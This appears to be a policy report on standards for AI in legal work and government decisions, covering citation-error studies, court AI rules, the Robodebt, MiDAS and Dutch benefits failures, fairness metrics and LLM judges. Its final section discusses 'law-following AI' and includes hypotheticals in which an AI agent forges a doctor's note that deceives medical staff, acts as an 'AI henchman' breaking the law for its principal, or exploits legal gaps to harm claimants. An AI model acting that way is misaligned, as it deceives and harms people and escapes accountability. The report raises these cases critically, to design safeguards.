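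In another comparison, law professors generally preferred AI answers on contract law to answers written by other professors. As Williams notes, the professors judged which answer was better for students, not whether it was correct. A polished answer with one serious error could therefore win.

AI may also help to check citations, but results so far are mixed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted citation errors into 1,300 excerpts from briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working in several steps with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right, was only 55.0%. This implies that about 41% of its flags were right, or about 120 false alarms for every 84 bad citations caught (own arithmetic). According to Williams, the models reliably detected non-existent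 cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content. The errors they detected reliably are also the easiest for people to look up.

*Commit or Abstain?* found that citation hallucinations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so current models may do better, but a buyer should ask for a test of the current version rather than assume this.

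None of these studies scored complete briefs, which is what a court receives.

### More than 2,000 court cases, and no error rate

The best-known evidence of AI errors in law is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. Published counts of its cases vary with the date they were taken. Goodman reports 1,598 cases on June 9, 2026, and the legal software company Vaquill (2026) reports 2,184 on October 10, including 1,492 in the United States. *Commit or Abstain?* gives 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026, and Williams cites more than 2,293.

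Nobody knows how many court papers people have drafted with AI, so the error rate can't be calculated, and it could be rising or falling. If fabrications turned up in 1,000 of 100,000 AI-assisted filings one year and in 2,000 of 400,000 the next, the count would double while the rate fell from 1% to 0.5%.

The count also leaves out most kinds of failure. Charlotin includes cases where a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database omits fabrications that lawyers removed before filing and those that nobody noticed. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes a separate analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. These are all errors of commission, and the Brooklyn brief would not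 enter the database because nothing in it is invented.

In the same analysis, 60% of the US cases involved people without lawyers. They may use AI more often, check it less, or face opponents who look harder for errors, so this figure doesn't show that they make more errors per filing. The database shows that professionals also miss errors, and that errors occur even with AI products made for legal work. Social Science Space lists products from Westlaw and LexisNexis among the tools involved in cases up to December 2025.

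### What the rules require of users

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies its model ethics rules to generative AI. ABA opinions are advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limitations, for which they may draw on other people's expertise. How much of its output they must check depends on the tool and the task. They also need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from its inputs, according to Vaquill's (2026) guide to the opinion.

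The opinion allows less verification where earlier testing gives the lawyer a "reasonable basis" for relying on the results. Good published tests would therefore be worth money to law firms, because they would justify lighter checks on tasks where a tool does well. But a lawyer may have only a few personal trials to go on. A lawyer who has seen a tool summarise short documents well could easily come to trust the arguments it draws from long ones, where the error rate may be quite different.

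New York's rule, known as Part 161, took effect on June 1, 2026. Under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), lawyers and parties may use AI to prepare court papers and should not have to disclose it. The order also contains a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge adopts it, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must check it thoroughly and personally confirm that it contains no invented material, such as a made-up case or statute. Their signature certifies that they did so, and they risk sanctions if they did not. *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* (Paykin, 2026) treats this review duty as part of the statewide rule, but the order includes it only in the optional model rule.

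The courts' AI committee thought certification by signature would work better than a ban or a disclosure duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro-AI Policies Embraced by Court Advisory Panel* (2026). A bill in the state legislature would instead require a separate affidavit disclosing AI use and certifying that a human checked the content. Paykin objects that the bill's definition of generative AI would cover spell checkers, and that the bill has no penalty for people who omit the affidavit. He also argues that existing rules work. In January 2026 a New York appellate court used them to sanction a lawyer and a litigant over 23 fabricated cases.

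Courts probably have enough power to punish fabrication, as Paykin argues, but they sanction the user, and only after the filing. Neither Opinion 512 nor Part 161 requires a vendor to show anything before it sells an AI lawyer. The model rule also requires lawyers to review only for fabrication, so the Brooklyn brief would satisfy it, although the lawyer could still have breached the separate duty of competence.

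People without lawyers face much the same duties. New York's existing rule on signatures binds every party, and the model rule covers "attorneys and parties". The New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* describes a Brooklyn case in which the court said that self-represented litigants, like attorneys, must follow the rules on AI. New York's court system tells its staff that general-purpose AI is unsuitable for legal research, yet a chatbot may be the only help a tenant has. The tenant can reasonably be expected to look up whether a case exists, but working out whether it still applies is much harder without training or a subscription to a legal database.

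### Compared with a lawyer, or with no help?

One common view is that an AI lawyer should have to match a competent human lawyer, because the client and the court rely on it for the same things. A court filing can waive a defence or miss a deadline whoever drafted it, and the judge will not reopen the case just because the client used a cheaper drafter. A lower standard could also leave poor people with permanently worse service and weaken the pressure to fund legal aid.

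Critics of requiring AI tools to match a lawyer argue that the tools should be compared with the help people would otherwise have. Low-income Americans don't get enough help with 92% of their civil legal problems, so a standard that excluded every tool worse than a lawyer would often prevent bad advice by leaving people with no advice. The Legal Services Board's reviewers accept that weighing risks against benefits is not straightforward when the alternative is no legal support.

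However, "insufficient help" includes some help, so in some of those cases the alternative to AI may be a court help desk or a good leaflet. Bad advice can also be worse than none. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by Simon Willison, isn't surprised that people who can't afford a lawyer depend on cheap AI tools, but she calls it a scandal that these tools have damaged so many of their cases.

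An invented example shows how the two views differ. Of 1,000 tenants with a valid defence to eviction, 200 would raise it without help, 900 with a lawyer and 460 with an AI tool. The 460 include 300 who would not have raised the defence without the tool, but 40 of the original 200 are worse off because the tool gives them a wrong deadline and they lose their defence. The tool falls short of a lawyer by 440 tenants, so it fails that comparison, but it passes the comparison with no help because 260 more tenants raise the defence.

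The comparison with no help is better for deciding whether such a tool should be available at all, but an average gain shouldn't excuse harms that the vendor could easily prevent. A vendor can look up every citation before showing it to the user, and can send questions about deadlines to a fixed table or a human. So a sensible standard would require a measured improvement over the help people actually have, plus a strict limit on errors that leave someone worse off. A tool that a paying client uses in place of a lawyer should be compared with a lawyer.

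### Thresholds for three tasks

The same error rate does more harm when the user is unlikely to notice the error. If a standard fixes the share of errors that may get through, the formula for uncaught errors gives the error rate it can allow:

permitted error rate = tolerated uncaught rate ÷ (1 − catch rate)

For a research memo, the standard might allow uncaught omissions of the controlling law on 4% of questions, since the lawyer will do more work before anyone acts on the memo. If the lawyer catches half of the omissions, the tool can miss the controlling law on 8% of questions. For a filed brief, the limit on uncaught omissions might be 1%, so the tool can miss the controlling law on 2% of questions if the lawyer again catches half. An unrepresented person may catch none, so with the same 1% limit the tool can miss it on only 1%. All the figures here and in the table are illustrative.

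| | Research memo for a lawyer | Brief filed in court | Advice to an unrepresented person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authorities | At most 1 in 1,000 citations | None after an automatic lookup | None after an automatic lookup |
| Controlling law missed | At most 8% of questions | At most 2% | At most 1% |
| Wrong deadline | Flag for the lawyer to confirm | None after a check against the court's rules | At most 1 in 1,000, with the official source shown |
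| Out of its depth | State what it could not find | Leave the passage for the lawyer to write | Refer to a named service in at least 99% of test cases that need one |

The limit on missed law is strictest for unrepresented people, although those who would compare a tool with having no help would make it most lenient for them. They are partly right, because if a tool misses the controlling law on 5% of questions and tenants without help miss it on 60%, refusing the tool would do more harm than good. A regulator could relax this limit where tests with real users show a large benefit, and keep the limits on invented cases and wrong deadlines. It should also test whether referrals get people help, because a tool could meet the table's standard by sending a tenant to a legal aid office that has stopped taking cases.

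## Standards for AI that decides or recommends decisions about people

Accuracy isn't enough for a government AI that decides or recommends decisions about people. An agency can correctly calculate a debt under a rule it had no power to make, or send a correct decision to a claimant's old address.

### Six requirements and their measures

| Requirement | What it means | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
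| Lawful basis | The law allows the agency to decide in this way | Share of the system's decision rules that an independent lawyer can trace to a statute or ruling; anything below 100% fails |
| Like treatment | Cases that differ only in irrelevant ways get the same result | Resubmit cases with the names, wording and order of facts changed, and count how often the result changes |
| Comparable error rates | No group suffers far more wrong decisions than another | Wrong accusations and wrong refusals in each group |
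| Honest reasons | The stated reasons produced the result | Change the fact that the reasons rely on, and count how often the result changes as it should |
| Notice | People learn of the case against them in time to respond | Share of a sample who received the notice and can explain what it is about |
| A working appeal | Wrong decisions get corrected | Share of all wrong decisions that appeals correct |

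The test of reasons is especially important for language models, which can write a fluent justification for almost any result. Suppose a model refuses a claim and gives the claimant's high earnings as the reason. A tester lowers the earnings below the limit and runs the case again. If the model still refuses, either the earnings did not cause the first refusal or another, unstated reason was enough to cause it. The tester should also change details that the explanation leaves out, such as the claimant's surname, and check that the result stays the same.

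The success rate of appeals is a poor substitute for the measure in the table. If 40% of appeals succeed, the agency may be wrong in 40% of all its decisions or in 2%, depending on who appeals. To find the actual error rate, someone has to review a random sample of the cases that nobody appealed and decide them again.

Three public failures show what these requirements could have prevented. All three systems predate ChatGPT, and two of them ran on fairly simple rules.

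### Robodebt: correct sums under an unlawful rule

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, commonly called Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme used tax office figures for longer periods. The software spread those figures evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference or owe a debt.

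Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13. Averaging the year's A$26,000 assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. The worker appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, although every report was true.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on income averaging.

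The software correctly applied a faulty rule, so a tester who compared its output with the specification could have found no errors. Checking a few hundred debts against people's payslips would have exposed the problem quickly. Automation made averaging the standard method. Officials had previously used it rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the Royal Commission's report as quoted by the legal magazine LSJ.

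A requirement to show a lawful basis would have stopped Robodebt before it began, but such a requirement only works if someone with the power to refuse has to read the legal advice. Lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging would not be legal, but the manager of the department's appeals branch admitted to the Royal Commission that she had not read the advice, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a similar requirement, that policy proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question.

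### MiDAS: silence as proof of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find and punish fraud from October 2013 until August 2015, when the agency switched off the automatic decisions. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* in 2020. When MiDAS detected a discrepancy between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If they didn't, the system recorded that they had intentionally committed fraud, although it had no means of assessing intent. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant denied any intent.

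The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. The agency demanded that Patti Jo Cahoo repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty after she failed to answer a questionnaire posted to her online account. She admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. But the agency's new questionnaire no longer warned claimants that failing to respond would lead to a finding of fraud. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved, and several of the agency's letters to her old address came back undelivered.

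In August 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the results of its review of 62,784 fraud determinations that people had not appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) had reported a 93% reversal rate, but that figure came from a review of only some of the cases.

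These are error rates for findings of fraud, not for findings of overpayment. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. MiDAS may therefore have detected overpayments tolerably well, even though its fraud findings were mostly wrong. An evaluation that checked only whether people owed money would have missed the false fraud findings, which were the more serious error.

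An investigator had taken part in the other 22,589 cases, and the agency still reversed 44% of them. The two percentages don't show how much investigators improved decisions, since they may have received different kinds of cases. But staff could use the same decision trees as the computer, so a bad rule could lead them to the same errors. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, attributes 72% of the reversals it covers to averaging wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged income.

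It can also be hard to tell whether a person decided a case. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Mendyk. But the computer records labeled each change of status "batch", the term for automatic steps, and the changes came seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The programmers could reasonably answer that they built what the agency ordered. The agency alone controlled the decision trees, and one contractor had advised it to have an examiner review the system's recommendations. But some errors came from the system's design, such as two different notices with the same title and form number.

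A notice requirement would probably have prevented the worst harm from MiDAS. The agency could have sent the questionnaire to 500 claimants and telephoned everyone who did not reply. It would soon have learned that many of them had never seen the message. A lawful-basis review might have prevented the rest of the harm. In September 2015 a US Department of Labor official told the agency that every fraud finding needs a complete investigation and that an automated system may not make the finding, according to a 2021 opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency's director replied that her staff had searched the federal rules and found no such limit. The department formally found a violation that November.

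Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action (State of Michigan, 2022). The courts never fully settled what notice the Constitution requires. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the alleged seizures without prior notice or a hearing would violate a clearly established right. By 2023 only four claimants remained in that case, and the evidence showed that each had received notices months or years before losing any money. The court therefore ruled that two supervisors were immune and did not decide whether the notices were adequate (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, FindLaw). An agency shouldn't treat the ruling as approval of MiDAS, or wait for a court to set its standard of notice.

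### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros in childcare benefits, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). The process included a risk classification model that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model's inputs included "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and that people without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores.

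The Dutch data protection regulator found that the tax authority should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014 but still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018 (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The regulator called the processing unlawful and discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*).

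The like-treatment test would have shown within an afternoon that citizenship affected the model's scores. A tester would submit the same application twice, changing only the answer about citizenship, and compare the scores. Removing the citizenship field would not be enough to pass, because other data, such as a postcode, can stand in for nationality. The tester should therefore also compare error rates between groups.

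But the model only helped choose whom to investigate. The ruinous debts came from a legal rule that could cost parents the whole year's benefit for a small paperwork error. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. Until then, a lawyer checking for a lawful basis would have found one, and parents who appealed lost. A standard therefore also needs a measure of severity, such as the share of cases in which the agency demands back more than the person was overpaid. An unusually high share should go to ministers or the legislature, even if every court has approved the rule.

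| | Error in the legal rule | Error in the system's design | Requirement most likely to have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged income treated as proof of a debt | Little; the software followed the rule | Lawful basis |
| MiDAS | Silence and averaged wages treated as fraud | Confusing notices; no way to assess intent | Notice, then lawful basis |
| Dutch benefits | Full repayment for small failings | Citizenship used to score risk | Like treatment for the model; a severity check for the rule |

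### One mistake, repeated in every case

A system that misapplies a rule gets every case of that type wrong, whereas an official who misunderstands the rule gets only their own cases wrong. An average error rate does not reveal the system's *correlated error*.

Suppose 100 officials decide 1,000 cases each, and each official has an independent 5% chance of misreading a rule in a way that makes all their decisions wrong. On average, 5,000 of the 100,000 decisions will be wrong, and about 98% of the time the number will be between 1,000 and 10,000. If one system with the same 5% chance of misreading the rule replaces the officials, the average is still 5,000, but there is a 95% chance of no such errors and a 5% chance that all 100,000 decisions are wrong.

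The system's error is also harder to notice. When five officials out of 100 misread a rule, their colleagues decide similar cases differently, and a supervisor or a claimant's lawyer may ask why. A single system applies the same misreading to every similar case, so comparing its decisions doesn't reveal the error. This limits the like-treatment test. Robodebt could have passed it by treating everyone with the same records in the same unlawful way.

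Officials can also make correlated errors if they all follow one manual, as the MiDAS investigators partly did. A central system has an advantage, since one repair fixes every future case and, with a good log, the agency can identify every past one. Whether anyone uses this advantage depends on what the agency has to do after losing an appeal.

Ordinary appeals correct one case at a time, so a successful appeal doesn't help other people who received the same wrong decision but didn't appeal. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total. Even if all of these appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about 10% of the wrong findings, as measured by later reversals (own arithmetic). The agency found the other 44,000 or so only because it reopened cases that nobody had appealed.

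The Australian government had the evidence it needed on Robodebt but did not act on it. *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister's account on the Department of Social Services website, cites the Commission's count of 424 cases in which the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging, or roughly one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt. The government neither appealed these rulings nor changed its policy. As The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains, an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public, so by not appealing the department kept the rulings out of public view. The appeals manager told the Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, though the staff had other work.

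The Royal Commission recommended a system for alerting senior officials to significant rulings, and the publication of first-instance decisions that matter for social security law or policy. It also recommended that agencies disclose automated decision-making, open their business rules to independent experts and give people a clear path to review. These proposals would make errors easier to find, but they don't require anyone to reopen other cases affected by the same error. A standard for automated decisions should include that requirement.

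When a tribunal rejects a rule or finds a defect in the software, the agency would have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to appeal or accept the ruling, and would meanwhile suspend collection in all similar cases. If it accepts the ruling or loses the appeal, it would search its records for every decision involving the same rule or defect and reopen each one without waiting for the people affected to apply. A rise in successful appeals of one type should trigger the same search, because most tribunals decide only the case in front of them and may not notice a pattern.

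Reopening a case does not always mean reversing the decision, and 15% of MiDAS's computer-only findings were upheld on review. But sometimes the defect alone is enough to cancel the decision. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared Robodebt decisions invalid if they met a list of conditions, chiefly that the agency had relied solely on averaged tax data. A computer could check most of those conditions, provided the agency had recorded the evidence behind each debt.

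Agencies will object that this is expensive, and that one mistaken tribunal member could halt a whole programme. The right to appeal within the fixed period answers much of the second objection, and a court could allow collection to continue in urgent cases. The first objection is correct, but correcting errors late is also expensive. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation for Robodebt, on top of about A$112 million from the first settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers running the new settlement expect to begin paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

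### Equal error rates for different groups

A requirement for "equal error rates" is too vague to be a standard, because errors can be equal in several ways that conflict. In fraud detection, for example, it sounds fair to equalise the *false-positive rate*, which is the share of honest people whom the system flags. It also sounds fair to equalise the *predictive value*, which is the share of flagged people who committed fraud.

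Suppose a system screens two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 200 people have committed fraud, and in group B, 50 have, so their *base rates* are 20% and 5%. In both groups, the system flags 80% of the people who committed fraud and 10% of those who did not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who committed fraud | 200 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged (80%) | 160 | 40 |
| Honest people | 800 | 950 |
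| Wrongly flagged (10%) | 80 | 95 |
| Predictive value | 160 ÷ 240 = 67% | 40 ÷ 135 = 30% |

Two-thirds of flags in group A are correct, but most flags in group B are wrong. An official who trusts flags in both groups equally will do more harm in group B. To raise group B's predictive value to 67% while still catching 40 offenders, the system could wrongly flag only 20 honest people in that group. Group B's false-positive rate would then fall to about 2%, and honest people in group A would be almost five times as likely as those in group B to be wrongly flagged.

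Nor can the agency keep B's false-positive rate at 10% and find more offenders to make up the difference. With 95 honest people flagged, it would need 190 correct flags for a predictive value of 67%, and group B contains only 50 offenders. It could equalise both measures by catching far less of the fraud in group A, but then the groups would differ on a third measure. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general relationship in 2017, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*:

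false-positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value × share of offenders caught

If the base rates differ, the other three quantities cannot all be equal unless the system never flags an honest person or catches no offenders. Better software can shrink the gap but cannot make all three equal.

A standard must therefore specify which error matters most for the decision at hand. When a flag leads directly to a penalty, the false-positive rate should matter most, since an honest person has a strong claim not to face a higher risk of punishment because of other people's fraud. When an official will fully investigate each flagged file, predictive value matters more than it does for a penalty, because it shows how far the official should trust a flag. An investigation is still a burden, so the agency should publish both figures.

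The standard also needs an absolute limit on false-positive rates, because an agency could otherwise equalise them across groups by accusing more honest people in the group that had the lower rate.

All these figures depend on knowing who committed fraud, and past enforcement records are a poor source for that. If an agency investigates foreign nationals twice as often, it will tend to find more fraud among them even where the true rates are equal. A model trained on MiDAS's fraud findings would have learned from labels that the state later judged mostly wrong. The base rates should come from a random sample of cases that people investigate without seeing the system's scores. The Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism goes further and wants the government to stop using large-scale data profiling to detect fraud, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks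 in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). Stopping seems the right default for agencies that cannot or will not collect a random sample.

### Language models as judges

Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules, whereas a language model can also interpret a rule and weigh arguments about it. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago tested OpenAI's GPT-4o by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case and varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically. The defendant's portrayal should not have affected the legal question.

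GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did roughly the opposite. Posner and Saran instructed the model to behave more like the judges, but this didn't work. In the original experiment, the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy, not the defendant's character. So human judges may also fail the honest-reasons test.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in another experiment. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while 52% of the judges did. That 52% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the gap is far too large to be chance. The other judges may not all have been wrong, though, because some judges worked under a flexible standard instead of a strict rule, and the researchers had to decide which result counted as correct.

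Jonathan Choi, a law professor, reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He asked models to interpret legal language, reworded the questions without changing their substance, and compared the answers with a survey of ordinary readers. The answers varied a good deal with the wording, the model and the method of turning its output into a verdict, and they matched the readers' understanding poorly.

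These results are compatible because Posner and Saran used cases where the law pointed fairly clearly to one side, while Choi studied disputed meanings, where a small change can alter the answer. A court that relied only on *Silicon Formalism* might approve a model for contract disputes in which the parties' wording of the case could decide the outcome. The models are also more than a year old, so a court should repeat both kinds of test on the version it plans to use, with several rewordings of each case.

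Consistency with precedent matters because people can plan around settled law and lower courts have to follow higher ones, but it is only part of what a good judge provides. A system that followed Dutch precedent before October 2019 would have approved ruinous repayments. In Australia, a system trained on published decisions would have lacked most of the rulings against Robodebt, because the tribunal did not publish them. A better test than consistency alone would score whether the model follows binding authority, identifies facts that make a precedent inapplicable, and flags for a human judge any line of cases that looks unjust or outdated. Testers could use cases from shortly before a higher court changed the law. They shouldn't require the model to predict the change, but they could check whether it identified the arguments that later won.

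### Which decisions to keep for people

One reason to reserve some decisions for humans is dignity. A person who may lose their liberty or their children has a claim to be heard by someone who can understand what that loss means. Another reason is accountability. A judge signs the decision and can be questioned or removed, whereas responsibility for MiDAS was spread across an agency, two contractors and several directors. Humans can also show mercy when the law allows it and the usual result would be cruel.

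But people also suffer while they wait for a human decision. In *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System*, Buckland (2025), a former British justice secretary, notes a backlog of more than 70,000 criminal cases in the Crown Court of England and Wales, with victims and witnesses waiting several years to give evidence. He expects more and more people to consent to automated decisions if they are cheap and fast. He still wants state courts to uphold independent decision-making, above all in criminal and family cases, and warns against a "devolve and forget" approach to technology. Human judges are also inconsistent, as the 52% in the car accident case suggests, and some are biased.

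One side may call the judges' response to a sympathetic defendant in the war crimes experiment mercy, while the other may call it bias. On a narrow question of law, it looks like bias, because an equally deserving defendant with a less sympathetic biography would lose. In sentencing, the same response could be proper, because the law usually lets judges consider a person's circumstances. The argument from mercy therefore holds only where the law gives the decision-maker discretion to show it. Human decision-makers do not always show mercy either, and the Dutch courts rejected the parents' appeals.

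An agency can compare delay directly with error. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit. Officials take six months and wrongly refuse 50 of them, while a system decides in a day and wrongly refuses 80. If everyone who is wrongly refused appeals to a human and wins, the system is much better for claimants as a group. If only 10% appeal, 72 people never get the benefit under the system, compared with 45 under the officials. The system then pays 920 people six months earlier, but 27 more people never receive the benefit. The agency could avoid most of this trade-off by letting the system approve claims and sending every proposed refusal to an official, though it would also need to check the approvals, since claimants may later have to repay overpayments.

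This suggests reserving decisions for humans based on what the decisions involve, not which institution makes them. A human should make any finding that a person acted dishonestly, any decision to take away liberty or separate a family, and any decision where the law asks for mercy or hardship to be considered. Michigan has moved in this direction by banning fraud findings that rest solely on discrepancies a computer identified. Routine grants, calculations and extensions of time are better candidates for automation, if the system meets the six requirements and people can appeal to a human.

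Some people would reserve far more decisions for humans because they think being judged by a machine is wrong in itself. Lowering the error rate wouldn't address that objection, but letting people choose a human hearing would partly address it. The human hearing has to be a practical option, though. If it takes three years and the automated one takes a day, a tenant owed a deposit or a worker owed wages will usually accept the automated hearing, whatever they think of it.

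## Obeying the law and resisting manipulation

A government AI could pass all six tests in the last section and still do harm. An official could order it to break the law, or a party to a case could trick it into giving them a favourable result. It could also go beyond its task without anyone asking it to.

### What law-following AI would do

The fullest proposal for AI that obeys the law is *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). Under this proposal, an AI agent would be loyal to its principal (the person or body it works for), but only within the law. It would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The paper's term for the opposite is an "AI henchman", an agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal on balance.

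Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues rely instead on language models' ability to read statutes and case law directly.

They do not think the agent must obey every law, and they are unsure which laws should bind it. They put central parts of constitutional and criminal law first, along with basic tort law (the law on compensating people for harm). Testers need a more definite answer, so an agency could publish a list of laws for each use. For a benefits system, the list might include the benefits statute, the rules on notice and appeals, privacy law and discrimination law.

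The agent also needs a way to decide whether an action is illegal when the law is unclear. If it relied on its own reading, it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. The paper favors having the agent predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to ignore ways of escaping punishment, such as bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon, because these do not make an act legal. But many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court, so the agent would have little to base a prediction on. It could consult a human lawyer in hard cases, though doing so for every legal question would make it much less efficient.

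The paper leaves room for the agent to take some legal risk. An agency would then have to specify how much, which should probably depend on whether the action is reversible. If the legality were in some doubt, the agent could still ask a claimant for another document but could not cut off the claimant's income.

If an agent refuses an order without reporting it to someone else, such as an inspector general, the official who gave the order may be the only person who knows. The definition of law-following AI covers only refusal, although an agent would presumably also have to report an order where the law requires it. In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, the research organisation Forethought separately proposes that software flag suspicious behaviour by government AI to courts or congressional committees.

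Reporting does more than refusal alone to stop an official who would give the order to someone else. But a mistaken report could expose confidential files or put an innocent official under investigation. A reasonable default would be to log every refusal and have a body outside the agency read the log, so that the AI does not have to decide whom to accuse.

### Why the case is strongest for government

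O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. Under US law the prisoner can sue the warden for violating a constitutional right, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue the agent, because it is not a legal person. The medical staff would not be liable either, because the agent deceived them. In some states the government itself is also immune, so the prisoner would have nobody to sue.

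Private companies do not have this immunity. Participants at a 2025 workshop in Cambridge disagreed about whether lawsuits would restrain companies that use AI agents. But few disputed that lawsuits would deter government AI less than they deter human officials, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

The original paper therefore proposes that anyone who wants to deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting, above all in government, should first have to show that it follows the law. It notes that the law already bars certain lawbreakers from many government jobs. It is much more tentative about what to require of private users. With an AI lawyer, there is often a human lawyer whom a client can sue and a regulator can discipline, so the case for a special requirement is weaker.

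A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an early online version of the proposal, objected that an AI that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. But that depends on whose preferences it follows, since an agent that did what the warden wanted would have stopped the medicine.

### Harm within the law

An agent that never breaks the law can still exploit gaps in it. Suppose an official wants to keep a group of claimants off a benefit but has no lawful ground to refuse them. The official orders the system to ask each of them for one more document every month, which the rules allow. The system checks each request separately and complies because none is illegal, and many claimants give up. A court might eventually find that the pattern of requests was an abuse of power.

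O'Keefe and colleagues concede that obeying the law will not always be enough, and they do not want it to be the only limit on an AI system. They acknowledge that many immoral acts are legal and that the law sometimes requires immoral acts. For example, an agent that predicted court decisions would have collected the Dutch childcare repayments.

Their defence is that someone has to set the limits, and that elected legislatures and independent courts have more legitimacy than an AI company. This argument is convincing in a working democracy, but less so where the government has captured the legislature or the courts. A standard could still add safeguards, such as requiring the system to refer a lawful order with unusually severe effects to a human before carrying it out.

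Participants at the workshop also worried that agents might obey the law too well. Rules that officials rarely enforce could suddenly affect everyone, even if legislators never expected this. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that perfect obedience is probably the wrong aim for many laws. The worry seems more serious for rules an agency enforces against the public than for rules that bind the agency itself. Few people would complain, for example, if a system always sent the notices the law requires.

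Another objection was that talk of an AI's legal duties could deflect attention from its developers. The proposal partly addresses this by leaving existing lawsuits against people and companies in place. But an agency could still blame "the system" in public, so the standard should name a responsible official.

### When the system and an official disagree

An AI system might refuse to suspend a benefit because it interprets the statute as requiring a hearing first, while an official interprets the same statute differently. Either could be right, since a judge who follows the literal text may disagree with one who looks to the law's purpose. The system's designers have to choose between such methods, and their choice affects every case the system handles.

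In the US executive branch, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind other officials. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a statute could require the government to use AI that rejects such an interpretation. They also see a danger in letting a single judge make the final decision, which could change the behaviour of every AI agent at once. They suggest that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear these disputes first.

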